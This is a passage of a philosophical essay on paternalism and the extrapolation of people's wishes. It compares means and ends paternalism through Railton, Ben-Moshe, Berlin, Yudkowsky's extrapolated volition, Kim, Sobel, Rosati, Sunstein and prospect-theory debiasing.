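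His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much better they would make him feel. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to act as though he did. Lonnie's aim of settling his stomach stays the same.

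Railton treats A+ as an adviser and asks what A+ would want for A, rather than what A+ would want for himself, because turning A into A+ changes his needs. Railton notes that A+ presumably wants no more information, since he already has all there is, but might well want A to seek some. A theory that copied A+'s own wants would wrongly imply that A has no use for learning anything. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, and the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's wording as designed to avoid it. The same wording helps with the Fred who loves guessing games, because an informed Fred can recommend that nobody tell the uninformed Fred the answer.

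Railton also explains why A should care what A+ thinks. People who wonder whether something they want is good for them usually suspect that they know too little or haven't thought carefully enough. They would doubt less if they learned that a fully informed version of themselves would still want them to want it, and more if they learned the opposite. Railton concedes that this reaction may be a fact about human psychology that no rule of logic requires.

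Much of this supports the means view. A+ has more knowledge, more imagination and better instrumental reasoning than A, but Railton doesn't give him better values. Unlike the official who steers everyone toward longevity, Railton accepts that some people's constitutions may make unappealing things essential to their flourishing. He would rather say that a cruel end is immoral, or that a philistine one lacks aesthetic value, than insist that such ends could never be part of anyone's good.

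But in Railton's theory, A+ also advises on what is good for A in itself, not just on means. Railton observes that people with markedly different desires, about careers or ways of life for instance, typically have different beliefs too. He suggests that everything A+ believes, taken together, may largely determine what A+ wants. If so, enough information could change what a person cares about for its own sake. Railton also warns that idealizing someone may disturb the interests it is supposed to reveal.

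Lonnie's case is easy partly because his ultimate aim is not in doubt. It is harder to say why A should defer to A+ about what to want for its own sake. If the reason is that A+ can see what is really worth wanting, the theory assumes the value it was supposed to explain. If A+ merely wants something different after learning more, it is unclear why A should follow him.

Railton's theory is about what is good for people, not about who may act on it. He expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal, but he thinks someone can live a normal life without ever recognizing some of their most fundamental interests.

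### Mr. R. and the Jehovah's Witness patient

Ben-Moshe asks what standard a paternalist uses when she decides that someone's evaluative judgment is mistaken. He uses "evaluative judgment" to mean a judgment about what is good or worthwhile, or about what one has reason to do. In *constitutive internal paternalism*, the standard is the person's own evaluative judgments as they would be under suitable conditions. In *constitutive external paternalism*, it comes from elsewhere, such as society's attitudes, a moral theory or the paternalist's own values.

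The physician who gives blood products to a Jehovah's Witness is an external paternalist because he judges by society's view of religion rather than the patient's own outlook.

Mr. R., the paralyzed rider who wants his ventilator disconnected, is forty-two and married with three children. He will need the ventilator and a wheelchair for the rest of his life. Two years before the fall, he considered the possibility of an accident like this and said that he would never prefer death, and that nothing mattered more to him than his family. The intern believes that the trauma has distorted his identity and cut him off from those values, so she is appealing to his own standard.

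Ben-Moshe describes two selves that could supply this standard. The *true self* is the fairly stable core of a person's most deeply held judgments. Evidence for it usually comes from the past, as with Mr. R.'s remarks to his wife. The *ideal self* is the current person with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgments, and evidence for it concerns how that person might come to think. If Mr. R. asks to die as soon as possible while insisting that he most values seeing his son get married next year, the inconsistency is a reason to suspect his ideal self would judge differently. Extrapolation is closer to the ideal self, which can disagree with the true self because a person with a fuller imagination might give up a deeply held conviction.

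This account partly answers the complaint, which Shiffrin and Cholbi share, that paternalists put their own judgment in place of someone else's. According to Ben-Moshe, an external paternalist substitutes her own values or other people's, but an internal paternalist substitutes the judgments that the person himself would make under suitable conditions. The answer is only partial because Mr. R. has not made those judgments, so the intern has to work out what they would be and may get them wrong.

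Unlike Fred, Mr. R. has no false belief mentioned in Ben-Moshe's description, and his doctors have explained his prognosis. Yudkowsky's four tests don't help the intern much. If she disconnects the ventilator, Mr. R. will not be alive to feel disappointment or regret. If she keeps him alive and he is later glad, his gladness will be partly a product of her intervention. He is already informed, and his request may be an attempt to escape a life he finds intolerable, in which case disconnection would achieve its purpose.

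She thinks Mr. R. is mistaken in what he now judges to be best, and her argument doesn't rely on his being wrong about any matter of fact. She would have a case like Fred's if he were, for example if he greatly overestimated how miserable he would be after a year on the ventilator.

### What Ben-Moshe concludes about means and ends

For this reason, Ben-Moshe doesn't simply classify the intern's proposal as means paternalism. He says that both internal and external paternalism can be construed as strong paternalism (ends paternalism), because they respond to supposedly mistaken ends and values. Internal paternalism is weaker and easier to justify than external paternalism.

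Ben-Moshe is surprised to find that most of what Dworkin and Conly say about means paternalism is also true of internal paternalism. The intern, too, can claim to respect what Mr. R. "really prefers" and where he ultimately wants to be. Ben-Moshe therefore warns that talk of what someone really values can hide an important difference. One paternalist accepts a person's current ends and helps him reach them, while another questions those ends in light of his true or ideal self. He thinks Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't distinguish between the two.

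Ben-Moshe then goes further and suggests that paternalists might do better to drop the distinction between means and ends. They would ask only whether the standard of error is internal or external to the person's point of view. Means paternalism would then be the extreme case of internal paternalism, where there is no gap between the current self and the true or ideal one. Fred is an example, since nobody needs to idealize his values to see that he should have box B. But Ben-Moshe says only that there is a case for this change, and he sees reason to keep the old distinction if it matters morally whether someone has made an evaluative error at all.

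If the old distinction between means and ends paternalism stays, acting on the wishes of Mr. R.'s ideal self is ends paternalism, but it has much of the justification of means paternalism. If the distinction is dropped, we no longer need to ask whether extrapolation corrects means or ends. So neither conclusion is that extrapolation only corrects means. On both, defenders of extrapolation still have a lighter burden of justification than external paternalists, especially if the person could come to accept his ideal self's authority by deliberating. Ben-Moshe is cautious about using this in practice, and allows that the risks of internal paternalism in medicine may outweigh its benefits.

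Ben-Moshe also rejects the argument that Mr. R. is misinformed about values in the same way that Mill's man on the bridge is misinformed about its condition, so that stopping either of them merely corrects a mistake. He replies that an external paternalist, such as the physician, could also describe the Jehovah's Witness as misinformed about values and claim to be correcting him.

### What the view needs to cover changes in basic values

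The means view is most convincing when someone's request rests on an identifiable false belief or a clumsy plan, and correcting the mistake leaves the person's purpose unchanged. This is true of Fred, Lonnie, the man with the banana and probably the friend with the lemonade. To extend the view to changes in basic values, its defenders need to show that the old values were mistaken attempts at something the person already cared about.

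In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and describes several mistakes Bob might be making. Bob might falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting that belief might change his instrumental values (what he wants as a means) but not his terminal values (what he wants for its own sake). Or he might have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. Clearing up that confusion would change what Yudkowsky calls his "expressed terminal values", because Bob would then state different general rules about which beings are ends in themselves.

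So Yudkowsky himself accepts that extrapolation can change more than instrumental values, at least as people express them. But he thinks of Bob's morality as something like a short computer program with a very long output, which Bob cannot simply read off. The principles Bob expresses are his guesses at that output, just as "box A" was Fred's guess at where the diamond was. On this view, correcting them would bring Bob closer to values he already had.

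Arbital similarly compares moral opinions to counting. People can miscount the apples on a table, and a pill that changed their count would not change the number of apples. A person's current opinions about what is right may likewise be an error-prone estimate of where their own thinking would lead. If a trustworthy AI told you that after more thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right.

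The comparison works only if there is a definite answer for the person to be wrong about. Everyone agrees on how to count apples, but there are many ways to give Bob more facts and arguments, and they may not all lead him to the same principles. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose objection prompted Yudkowsky's essay, asked in the comments exactly which empirical facts define Bob's morality. Without an answer, a defender of the means view can't tell whether extrapolation has corrected Bob's guess or changed his values. Bob's acceptance of the new principles afterward wouldn't be enough to show which happened, since he might accept them in either case.

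The approach also suits some people better than others. Someone who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, already treats his principles as provisional. He could welcome a correction to them much as Fred would welcome directions to box B. But the motorcyclist who loves the wind in his hair has no deeper aim that a love of safety would serve better, unless he also wants to have whatever tastes further reflection would give him.

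## The view that extrapolation replaces a person's ends

Critics of extrapolation think many cases are like the motorcyclist's. In their view, an idealized self with a different character is in effect another person with his own ends, so anyone who acts on the idealized self's wishes overrides the current self's ends while claiming to obey them.

### Berlin's argument about the real self

The classic argument for this view is much older than Yudkowsky's proposal. Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, an essay that began as an Oxford lecture in 1958, distinguishes negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He thinks that the idea of self-mastery may have been harmless at first. People who overcome a fear or a craving often feel that one part of them has brought another part under control, and they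 call the controlling part their real or higher self. Berlin describes how someone with power over others can get from there to tyranny:

1. It is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened.
2. A ruler can therefore think of himself as coercing people for their own sake, because he knows what they need better than they do. At most, this implies that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as he is.
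3. He then claims that they are already aiming at the goal. Each of them has a hidden rational will that seeks it, even if everything they feel, do and say suggests otherwise.
4. He treats this hidden will as their real self, and as the only self whose wishes count.
5. He concludes that when he forces people, he gives them what they have freely chosen, so they remain free however desperately they struggle.

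Berlin accepts that coercing someone for a good he cannot see may benefit him, and may even enlarge his liberty. He objects to the ruler's further claim that the person has already willed it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

The objection applies even if the ruler is right about what is good for people. Suppose he forces a man to be vaccinated against smallpox, and this saves the man's life. On an honest description, the ruler took a choice away from the man, and the benefit must be large enough to justify that. But if we say the man's real self chose the vaccination, the ruler took nothing from him and has nothing to justify. Berlin similarly argues that giving up some liberty for equality may be right, but is still a loss of liberty.

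Berlin also shows how an innocent case can lead to a sinister one. Mill would let a bystander hold back a man at a collapsing bridge, because the man cannot wish to fall into the water. The philosopher Fichte claimed to know what the uneducated Germans of his day wished to be, and he justified compelling them by the insight they would have later. Hegel and his British followers argued that "by obeying the rational man we obey ourselves", meaning ourselves as we would be if we were rational. Mill's bystander relies on a wish the man already has, whereas Fichte relied on wishes people would have only after he had educated them.

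Extrapolation can resemble either means paternalism or ends paternalism. Saying that Fred wants the box with the diamond describes something he already wants, but saying that he wants whatever he would want after years of moral education does not.

Yudkowsky avoids the impersonation by distinguishing Fred's decision from his volition. He never claims that Fred has chosen what his idealized self would choose. He also thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. Those reasons would not apply to an accurate and disinterested extrapolator, but Berlin's objection still would, because even a perfect prediction of what an altered Fred would choose is not a choice Fred has made.

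Berlin's argument shows only that people who act on an extrapolated wish cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were merely obeying. It doesn't show that they were wrong to act, or that the idealized self always has different ends. Whether the ends have changed depends on what a particular extrapolation does to a particular person.

### Fred's hatred of Steve

The clause "more the people we wished we were" is the part of Yudkowsky's formula most vulnerable to Berlin's objection, because it changes what Fred is like as well as what he knows. It applies to the case in which Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. A Fred with less hatred would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky does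 not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Steve's life is reason enough to stop Fred, and Yudkowsky says he would refuse to help with a murder anyway. He is asking only whether killing Steve would help Fred. Steve's interests are easier to set aside if Fred's plan is less violent. Suppose Fred means to bring a spiteful lawsuit that will make Steve lose some sleep and use up all of Fred's savings. A friend who knows about Fred's hatred and his wish to be rid of it hides the legal papers.

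The friend serves one of Fred's ends and defeats another. Dropping the lawsuit fits Fred's wish to be free of hatred, but he also wants to hurt Steve for its own sake. He wanted box A only for the diamond, so he has no further use for it once he gets the diamond from box B. Losing the lawsuit, however, leaves the actual Fred's wish to hurt Steve unsatisfied and as strong as ever, although the imagined Fred's has faded.

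Berlin calls it a form of sour grapes to believe that eliminating a desire is as good as satisfying it. He points out that if freedom were just the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to lose the wishes he had thwarted. Fred's friend has not conditioned him, but if she says that he has lost nothing because a calmer Fred wouldn't want to sue, she is relying on the same idea.

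She could also have tried to change Fred's mind without changing his ends. In the murder case, Fred already believes that hatred is no reason to kill. If someone could show him that hatred is his motive, he would have to stop by his own principle. That would change only a belief about himself, and he would still decide which of his ends comes first. Yudkowsky's extrapolation goes further by reducing the hatred and then going by what the resulting Fred wants.

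The two methods will often agree, but they can differ. Fred might admit that he hates Steve and decide that Steve deserves to die, whether or not any principle supports it. He would then have no false belief left to correct, but a calmer Fred would still recoil from the plan. An extrapolator who sides with the calmer Fred favors one of Fred's ends over another, even though Fred knew his own motives and chose the other. She may also be giving the end she favors more weight than it has now. If Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred is faint today, it prevails partly because it would grow stronger over many years.

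Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would see Fred's later regret as no different from regret at opening the wrong box. But in such a world Fred could remove his hatred whenever he liked, so if he knew about it and kept it, that would be some evidence that he wanted to keep it.

### Smokers who would rather smoke

Ends can also change when the extrapolator claims to correct only ignorance and weak will. Danny Scoccia makes this argument about nudges in *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018). Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges against smoking and overeating as means paternalism that leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Their libertarian critics reply that smoking and overeating are often perfectly rational, and that the nudges impose ends that the people being nudged reject.

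Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether these habits are rational, but he agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein fail to take people's true preferences seriously. He finds this especially clear in Sunstein's reply to the objection that nudging violates autonomy. He concludes that one can defend these nudges only as what he calls "prudential" paternalism, not as deference to people's own ends. Given what many smokers and overeaters prefer, such paternalism will often be ends paternalism.

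Prudential paternalism protects interests such as health, whether or not the person ranks them as highly as the paternalist does. It can therefore be either means or ends paternalism. A graphic warning that puts someone off cigarettes corrects his means if he cares more about his health than about smoking, but overrides his end if he knows the risks and would still rather smoke.

Thaler and Sunstein's standard of complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and willpower does not specify how much a person values health, so a smoker could meet it in full and keep smoking. To predict that he would quit, an official needs a further premise about how much he values a longer life. If she takes that premise from public health policy, she has supplied one of the ends herself.

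Thaler and Sunstein could reply that many smokers do want to quit, and the finding that cigarette taxes seem to make smokers happier gives this some support. Discouraging those smokers from smoking does defer to their own ends. Extrapolating one person's preferences is even easier to defend, because Scoccia is criticizing policies that treat a group of people alike although their ends differ. One of Sunstein's Choice Engines, advising one consumer at a time, could give the contented smoker different advice from the one who wants to stop. But it would have to learn from each smoker how much he values his health, and distinguish his real priorities from the effects of habit or denial.

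### Whether idealization gives a single answer

Kim (2023), in *Paternalism, respect and dialogue*, argues that this is impossible without favoring some values over others. Kim's main example is professional boxing, which some physicians and ethicists want to ban. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant studied boxers on the South Side of Chicago and found them keenly aware that others exploit them, comparing themselves to whores, slaves and stallions. They stay because they expect exploitation in any job, because a boxer can win without flattering his superiors, and because each believes he will be the exception who becomes rich and famous. Supporters of a ban may answer that a fully rational boxer would see that these reasons are not good enough.

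Kim tests this claim by imagining an ideally rational counterpart of Jim, an ordinary boxer. The counterpart makes no errors and knows general facts about the world, but doesn't know how poor Jim is, how well Jim tolerates pain or how much Jim enjoys risk. Kim takes this set-up from the Original Position, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it.

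The counterpart has to choose between a society that bans boxing and one that allows it. He might choose the ban because boxing pays badly and risks permanent brain damage. He might just as reasonably keep boxing legal, since he could turn out to love it and need not box if he doesn't. Neither choice is a mistake, because rationality does not settle whether protection from harm matters more than having an extra option. Whoever does the idealizing has to decide that. Kim adds that looking for a master principle to identify the correct idealization would lead to an infinite regress of idealizations.

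This version of the argument does not apply to Yudkowsky's or Railton's accounts, because Jim's counterpart knows less about Jim than Jim does, while the idealized selves in those accounts know more about the person than the person does. If the counterpart knew that Jim loves risk, Jim's own love of risk would give the counterpart a reason to keep boxing legal.

Kim replies that an extrapolator who wants to respect Jim's stable preferences must separate them from whatever clouds his judgment, and that there is no independent way to do this. Jim's readiness to be punched in the head might come from an innate love of thrills, or from a failure to appreciate what a brain injury would do to him. The idealized Jim keeps boxing if the extrapolator treats this readiness as temperament, but quits if she treats it as poor judgment. What looks like settled character may also come from his upbringing,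 or from a belief that he holds stubbornly and cannot defend. There is no obvious place to stop removing such influences, since normal and ideal powers of deliberation differ only in degree.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem. He uses "spread" for cases in which an extrapolation could come out in several ways, and he wants the AI to leave options open when the spread is large. If careful idealizations of Jim disagree, the extrapolator should report the disagreement and let him decide. In other cases they will agree. A man about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water should get the same advice whether the adviser cares more about his safety or his freedom. So Kim's objection doesn't apply to simple corrections, but it does apply to disputes about risk, work or religion, where people who cannot persuade someone are most tempted to appeal to an idealized version of him.

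Kim would rather have the experts and the boxers work out together, through conversation, what is good for the boxers. Kim does not think that Jim's own opinion should always prevail. Accepting it without asking for his reasons would be like humoring a small child. Kim thinks that starting an uninvited conversation about Jim's career is also paternalistic, but that it treats him as an equal. Such a conversation can change Jim's ends as much as an extrapolation can, but the actual Jim takes part in it and can say no.

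### Whether a fully informed self could speak for the actual one

Even if idealization gave a single answer, the idealized self might be a poor judge of the actual person's life. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raise this doubt about full information accounts of well-being, such as Railton's ideal adviser theory. According to these accounts, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood the lives open to her.

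Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. One of his main objections is that it would be hard for the adviser to compare two lives. To know what a nun's life and a soldier's life are like from the inside, she would apparently have to lead both. But the first life would affect how she experienced the second, and she might judge differently if she led them in the other order. Erasing her memory in between would remove that influence, but then she could no longer compare the two. Sobel also worries that an adviser used to far better experiences might judge the ordinary person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead.

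*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on extrapolating one person's volition, tries to avoid these objections by using many idealized versions of the person. It proposes simulating versions that start from different times and develop along different paths, and letting some of them vote and bargain as a parliament, so that no single version has to hold every life in mind. But one reader of the essay asked why a vote would be acceptable among different versions of one person if it is not an acceptable final answer when different people's values conflict.

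In his comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky denies that the adviser must feel the pull of each life. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an extrapolation to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would use his current values to judge his possible future experiences, including the experience of satisfying new desires. He also responds to the worry that the adviser would think the ordinary person better off dead. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser who imagined dropping to the ordinary person's level would see a terrible loss. Yudkowsky would build an adviser that doesn't judge by gains and losses from its own position. With an accurate model of the actual person, it could see that modest improvements would delight her.

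Judging changes by a person's current values protects his ends, but it limits what extrapolation can do. If he has never cared about other people, his future would be judged by values that give them no weight, so the extrapolation might never make him kinder, even if he would be glad of the change afterward. If new experiences may change the values used to judge them, the extrapolator needs a rule that allows compassion but excludes heroin, and to write it she has to decide which ends are worth acquiring. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his reply moves the problem of comparing lives into the design of the extrapolation more than it solves it. Philosophers discuss a related difficulty, which they call transformative experience.

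Rosati's first argument is that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, illustrates this with a woman who points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, and that empathy will make the adviser want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* finds a similar idea behind all theories that base a person's good on her desires, which is that the ends used to judge her life must not be completely alien to her own.

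Her second argument is that the adviser may not be a possible person. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", as Norlin puts it, is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves your tastes unchanged. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

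Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He says it is an empirical question whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes. He also points out that her arguments concern only *full* information. Rosati might accept a theory that asked what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, since Rosati herself describes favorable conditions as ones in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This retreat is sensible, but it gives up much of what Yudkowsky wanted, because it keeps the idealized self who knows where the diamond is but drops the one whose feelings the current self cannot share.

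### Wishes about one's own wishes

The best reply to these critics is that people have wishes about their own wishes, which philosophers call second-order desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Yudkowsky's procedure takes these desires into account. The extrapolator asks, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?", before working out what else Fred's volition contains. If Fred disowns his hatred, the extrapolator who leaves it out is applying Fred's standard, so nobody has to decide for him that hatred is bad.

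Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, uses the same idea against Rosati. Rosati argues that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The tactless woman may lack empathy and still wish to be kinder, which would give her a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser.

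This also answers much of Berlin's objection for people like her. The ruler in his argument appeals to a will that his subjects may not know they have. The woman already wishes to be kinder, and anyone can ask her about it.

But the reply only works for people who already disown the desire in question. The motorcyclist is happy to love the wind in his hair, and another Fred might think it honorable to hate his enemies. If the wish to be different appears only after the extrapolation, it belongs to the idealized self. Yudkowsky includes both things that people don't want to want and things that they "wouldn't want to want" if they knew more and thought faster. These are very different by Berlin's standard, because people actually hold only the first kind of disapproval.

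An extrapolator could confine herself to wishes people actually have, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose a gay man's parents taught him to be ashamed of his desires, and he sincerely wishes he didn't have them. If wishes about wishes always prevailed, his extrapolated volition would leave out his love life. A defender of extrapolation might reply that he would lose the shame if he knew more and feared less. That is probably true of many such men, but the extrapolator would then be correcting his wish about his desires by appeal to a self he has not become. The more she corrects people's wishes about their wishes, the less she can claim to be applying their own standards.

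People can also be undecided about what they want to be like. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase the spread, since uncertainty about that decision may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. The answer may depend on when the extrapolator asks. For example, Fred might disown his hatred on a quiet morning and defend it after meeting Steve in the street.

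Finally, wanting to change is different from wanting others to act as if the change had already happened. Fred may hope to outgrow his hatred in his own time and by his own efforts, and still resent a friend who hides his legal papers today. The friend has a better defense than an official who prizes longevity, because she can point to Fred's own view of his hatred. But unless he has asked for her help, she has still overridden what he is now trying to do.

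## The view that means and ends cannot be cleanly separated

Both sides of the dispute over extrapolation tend to assume that if we knew enough about Fred or the motorcyclist, we could say whether an intervention changes his means or his ends. Other writers doubt this because they think the answer can depend on how we describe a person's end, which moment of the person's life we ask about, or how the person would weigh two concerns he or she has never weighed. If they are right, there is sometimes no fact about whether an extrapolation concerns means or ends.

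### Four descriptions of one end

Sunstein relies on the distinction but points out that it depends on how broadly a person's end is described. If the end is "for life to go well", all paternalism is means paternalism, because even the most ambitious paternalist claims to be improving the person's life. If the end is "To smoke this cigarette right now!", nearly all paternalism is ends paternalism.

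Suppose an office worker called Nina goes outside for a cigarette every afternoon. One day a colleague who worries about her health takes the cigarettes from her coat and leaves nicotine gum in their place. Whether he has corrected her means or overridden her end depends on what she was trying to do:

1. To smoke this cigarette now. Gum can't achieve this, so he has overridden her end.
2. To relieve her craving for nicotine. Gum does this too, with less harm to her lungs, so he has corrected her means.
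3. To enjoy her break. If her enjoyment comes from the nicotine, the gum may do nearly as well. If it comes from the taste of smoke or the company of other smokers, he has respected her end but given her a worse means to it.
4. For her life to go well. He has corrected her means if the gum makes her life better on the whole. But the same would be true of an official who steered her into a convent, provided he was right that nuns live better lives.

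All four descriptions may be true of Nina at once, so we may not be able to choose between them by learning more about her. People who argue about paternalism can choose the description that suits them. Libertarian critics of anti-smoking nudges choose one near the top of the list, while Yudkowsky chooses one near the bottom when he treats Bob's principles about abortion as guesses at what Bob's own morality implies.

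Still, some descriptions are better than others. We can ask whether Nina would lose interest in the cigarette if she could get the further thing without it, as Fred loses interest in box A once he has the diamond. If she would happily skip the cigarette once the gum had relieved her craving, the first description is too narrow.

The fourth description is too broad, for a different reason. Smoking relieves a craving by causing something separate from the smoking. But if Nina counts an enjoyable smoke among the good things in her life, it is part of her life going well rather than a separate cause of it. Someone who takes it away to give her a better life is replacing her idea of a good life with his own. So even though everyone wants a good life, not all paternalism is means paternalism.

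The descriptions in between are harder to rule out. Most smokers want cigarettes for several reasons, and Nina might find that gum is fine on a workday but useless at a wedding. Her colleague can truthfully say that he served one of her ends, but not that it was the only one at stake.

### Selective disclosure

Sunstein thinks that even giving people accurate information can affect their ends, though it seems the safest way to correct only their means. The US government once considered giving each car a letter grade for fuel economy, but decided against it partly because buyers might mistake the grade for a verdict on the whole car. Sunstein thinks a grade would be slightly paternalistic about ends even if nobody made that mistake. The government doesn't grade cars on acceleration, color or coolness, so a grade for fuel economy makes buyers think about that feature more than the others. A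 plain fuel-economy label has the same effect to a lesser degree.

Suppose a buyer is torn between an economical car and a fast one, and chooses the economical one after reading the fuel-economy label. If she had forgotten about fuel costs, the label corrected a mistake. If she had already taken them into account, the label may have swayed her just by drawing her attention to them as she chose, even though everything on it was true.

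To avoid the problem, Sunstein says, a government would need direct access to all of a person's concerns and would have to provide accurate information about every one of them. He calls this science fiction, but Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more" describes something close to it. Extrapolation would therefore avoid the crudest kind of selectivity, but not the effects of attention, because a person can know many things and think about only a few of them at a time. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites research finding that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give to each part can depend on which part they happen to be thinking about. An extrapolator has to decide how vividly the idealized self pictures each fact, and that decision can affect what the idealized self wants.

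Sunstein warns against being "too fussy or clever" about the distinction between means and ends. Car buyers already care about money, so a fuel-economy label intrudes on their ends only modestly. He wouldn't consider it an intrusion at all if fuel costs were the feature buyers particularly lacked information about. This is sensible, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree, since the same label can mostly inform people and slightly steer them.

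### One person at two times

Sunstein thinks the distinction is even harder to draw when people change their minds over time. A person may want to smoke, drink and eat a lot, and later wish he had not. Stopping him at the earlier time overrides the end he has then but serves the one he will have later. To classify the intervention as means or ends paternalism, we would first have to decide whether his earlier or later end counts.

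An experiment that Infante and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to decide which of two conflicting choices is right. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. Hunger on the day of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, so the pattern looks irrational. But it doesn't follow that the apple was the right choice, because while hungry workers may overestimate how much they will enjoy the chocolate, full workers may underestimate it.

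Sunstein proposes that in hard cases like these we ask how an intervention affects the person's total welfare over time, counting all relevant values, instead of asking whether it concerns means or ends. He thinks this total is what people really care about.

The proposal works well when one of the competing considerations is very small. For example, a man might keep putting off a ten-minute form that would save him hundreds of dollars a year. The effort now is so small compared with the later savings that almost any way of adding up his welfare supports a reminder or a helpful default.

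Sunstein's definition of welfare defers to the chooser, which works less well when the chooser's standards change. Imagine a woman who climbs dangerous mountains at twenty-five and thinks a life without climbing would hardly be worth living. At sixty, with ruined knees, she thinks it was all vanity. By her earlier standard, the climbing years were the best of her life and worth the damage to her knees, but by her later one they were a waste. Giving both standards equal weight would introduce a third standard, which she holds at neither age.

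Some people also don't aim at the greatest total over a lifetime. They may care more about the next few years, or about finishing one great piece of work. If we tell them that they really want the greatest total, we describe their end almost as generally as "for life to go well", the description that made all paternalism look like means paternalism.

Sunstein admits that officials may find it very hard to work out what promotes welfare over time, and he takes this as a reason to prefer soft paternalism. But his proposal removes the special protection for people's ends in many disputes about smoking, drinking, diet and saving, the subjects paternalists care about most.

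### Correcting a cautious choice

Behavioral economists have developed a quantitative form of extrapolation for choices between risky options. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of how to make such choices rationally, a person should multiply the value (or "utility") of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

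People often choose differently. In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman presented in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and give losses more weight than equal gains. In the theory, they also replace probabilities with decision weights, so a 50 percent chance may count for less than half.

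In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct people's choices. An analyst fits the theory to a person's past choices and keeps the part that measures how much the person values each outcome. She treats loss aversion and distorted probabilities as biases and discards them, then uses expected utility theory to work out what the person would choose without those biases. Infante and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey about health risks. Johanna Thoma's *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) calls the method "CPT debiasing", after cumulative prospect theory, and asks whether it leaves people's ends alone.

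Suppose a woman values money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. She can take $45 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. She weights the 50 percent chance as 0.42, so the coin flip is worth 0.42 × 100 = 42 to her, and she takes the $45. An analyst debiases her choice by restoring the weight to 0.5, which raises the value of the coin flip to 50, and chooses the flip for her. The analyst hasn't changed how much the woman values money and so seems to have corrected only the means.

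This choice alone is compatible with expected utility theory, but it can conflict with her other choices. Suppose the woman also weights a 10 percent chance as 0.19 and a 5 percent chance as 0.13. Offered a 10 percent chance of $45, worth 8.55 to her, or a 5 percent chance of $100, worth 13, she takes the chance of $100. These are the earlier options with both probabilities cut to a tenth, which should make no difference under expected utility theory. If she prefers the $45 in the first case, she should prefer it in the second. To be consistent, she has to change one of her answers, and debiasing changes the first.

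Her caution about the coin could be a mistake, or it could reflect something she cares about. It would be a mistake if she thought the coin was biased against her. But the economist Robert Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, points out that in many of the experiments behind prospect theory, researchers tell people the exact probabilities. The participants clearly know them and still choose as if they did not. The figure of 0.42 may therefore describe how the woman chooses rather than what she believes.

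Thoma first objects that the woman's caution may reflect one of her ends. She may hate suspense, or want to be sure of going home with something. These are attitudes to the gamble itself, so a model that records only how much she values $45 and $100 leaves them out. An analyst could try to include them by describing the outcomes more fully, for example by treating "nothing, after turning down $45" as worse than plain "nothing". But the analyst would have to know which features the woman cares about, and may not be able to learn this from her choices alone.

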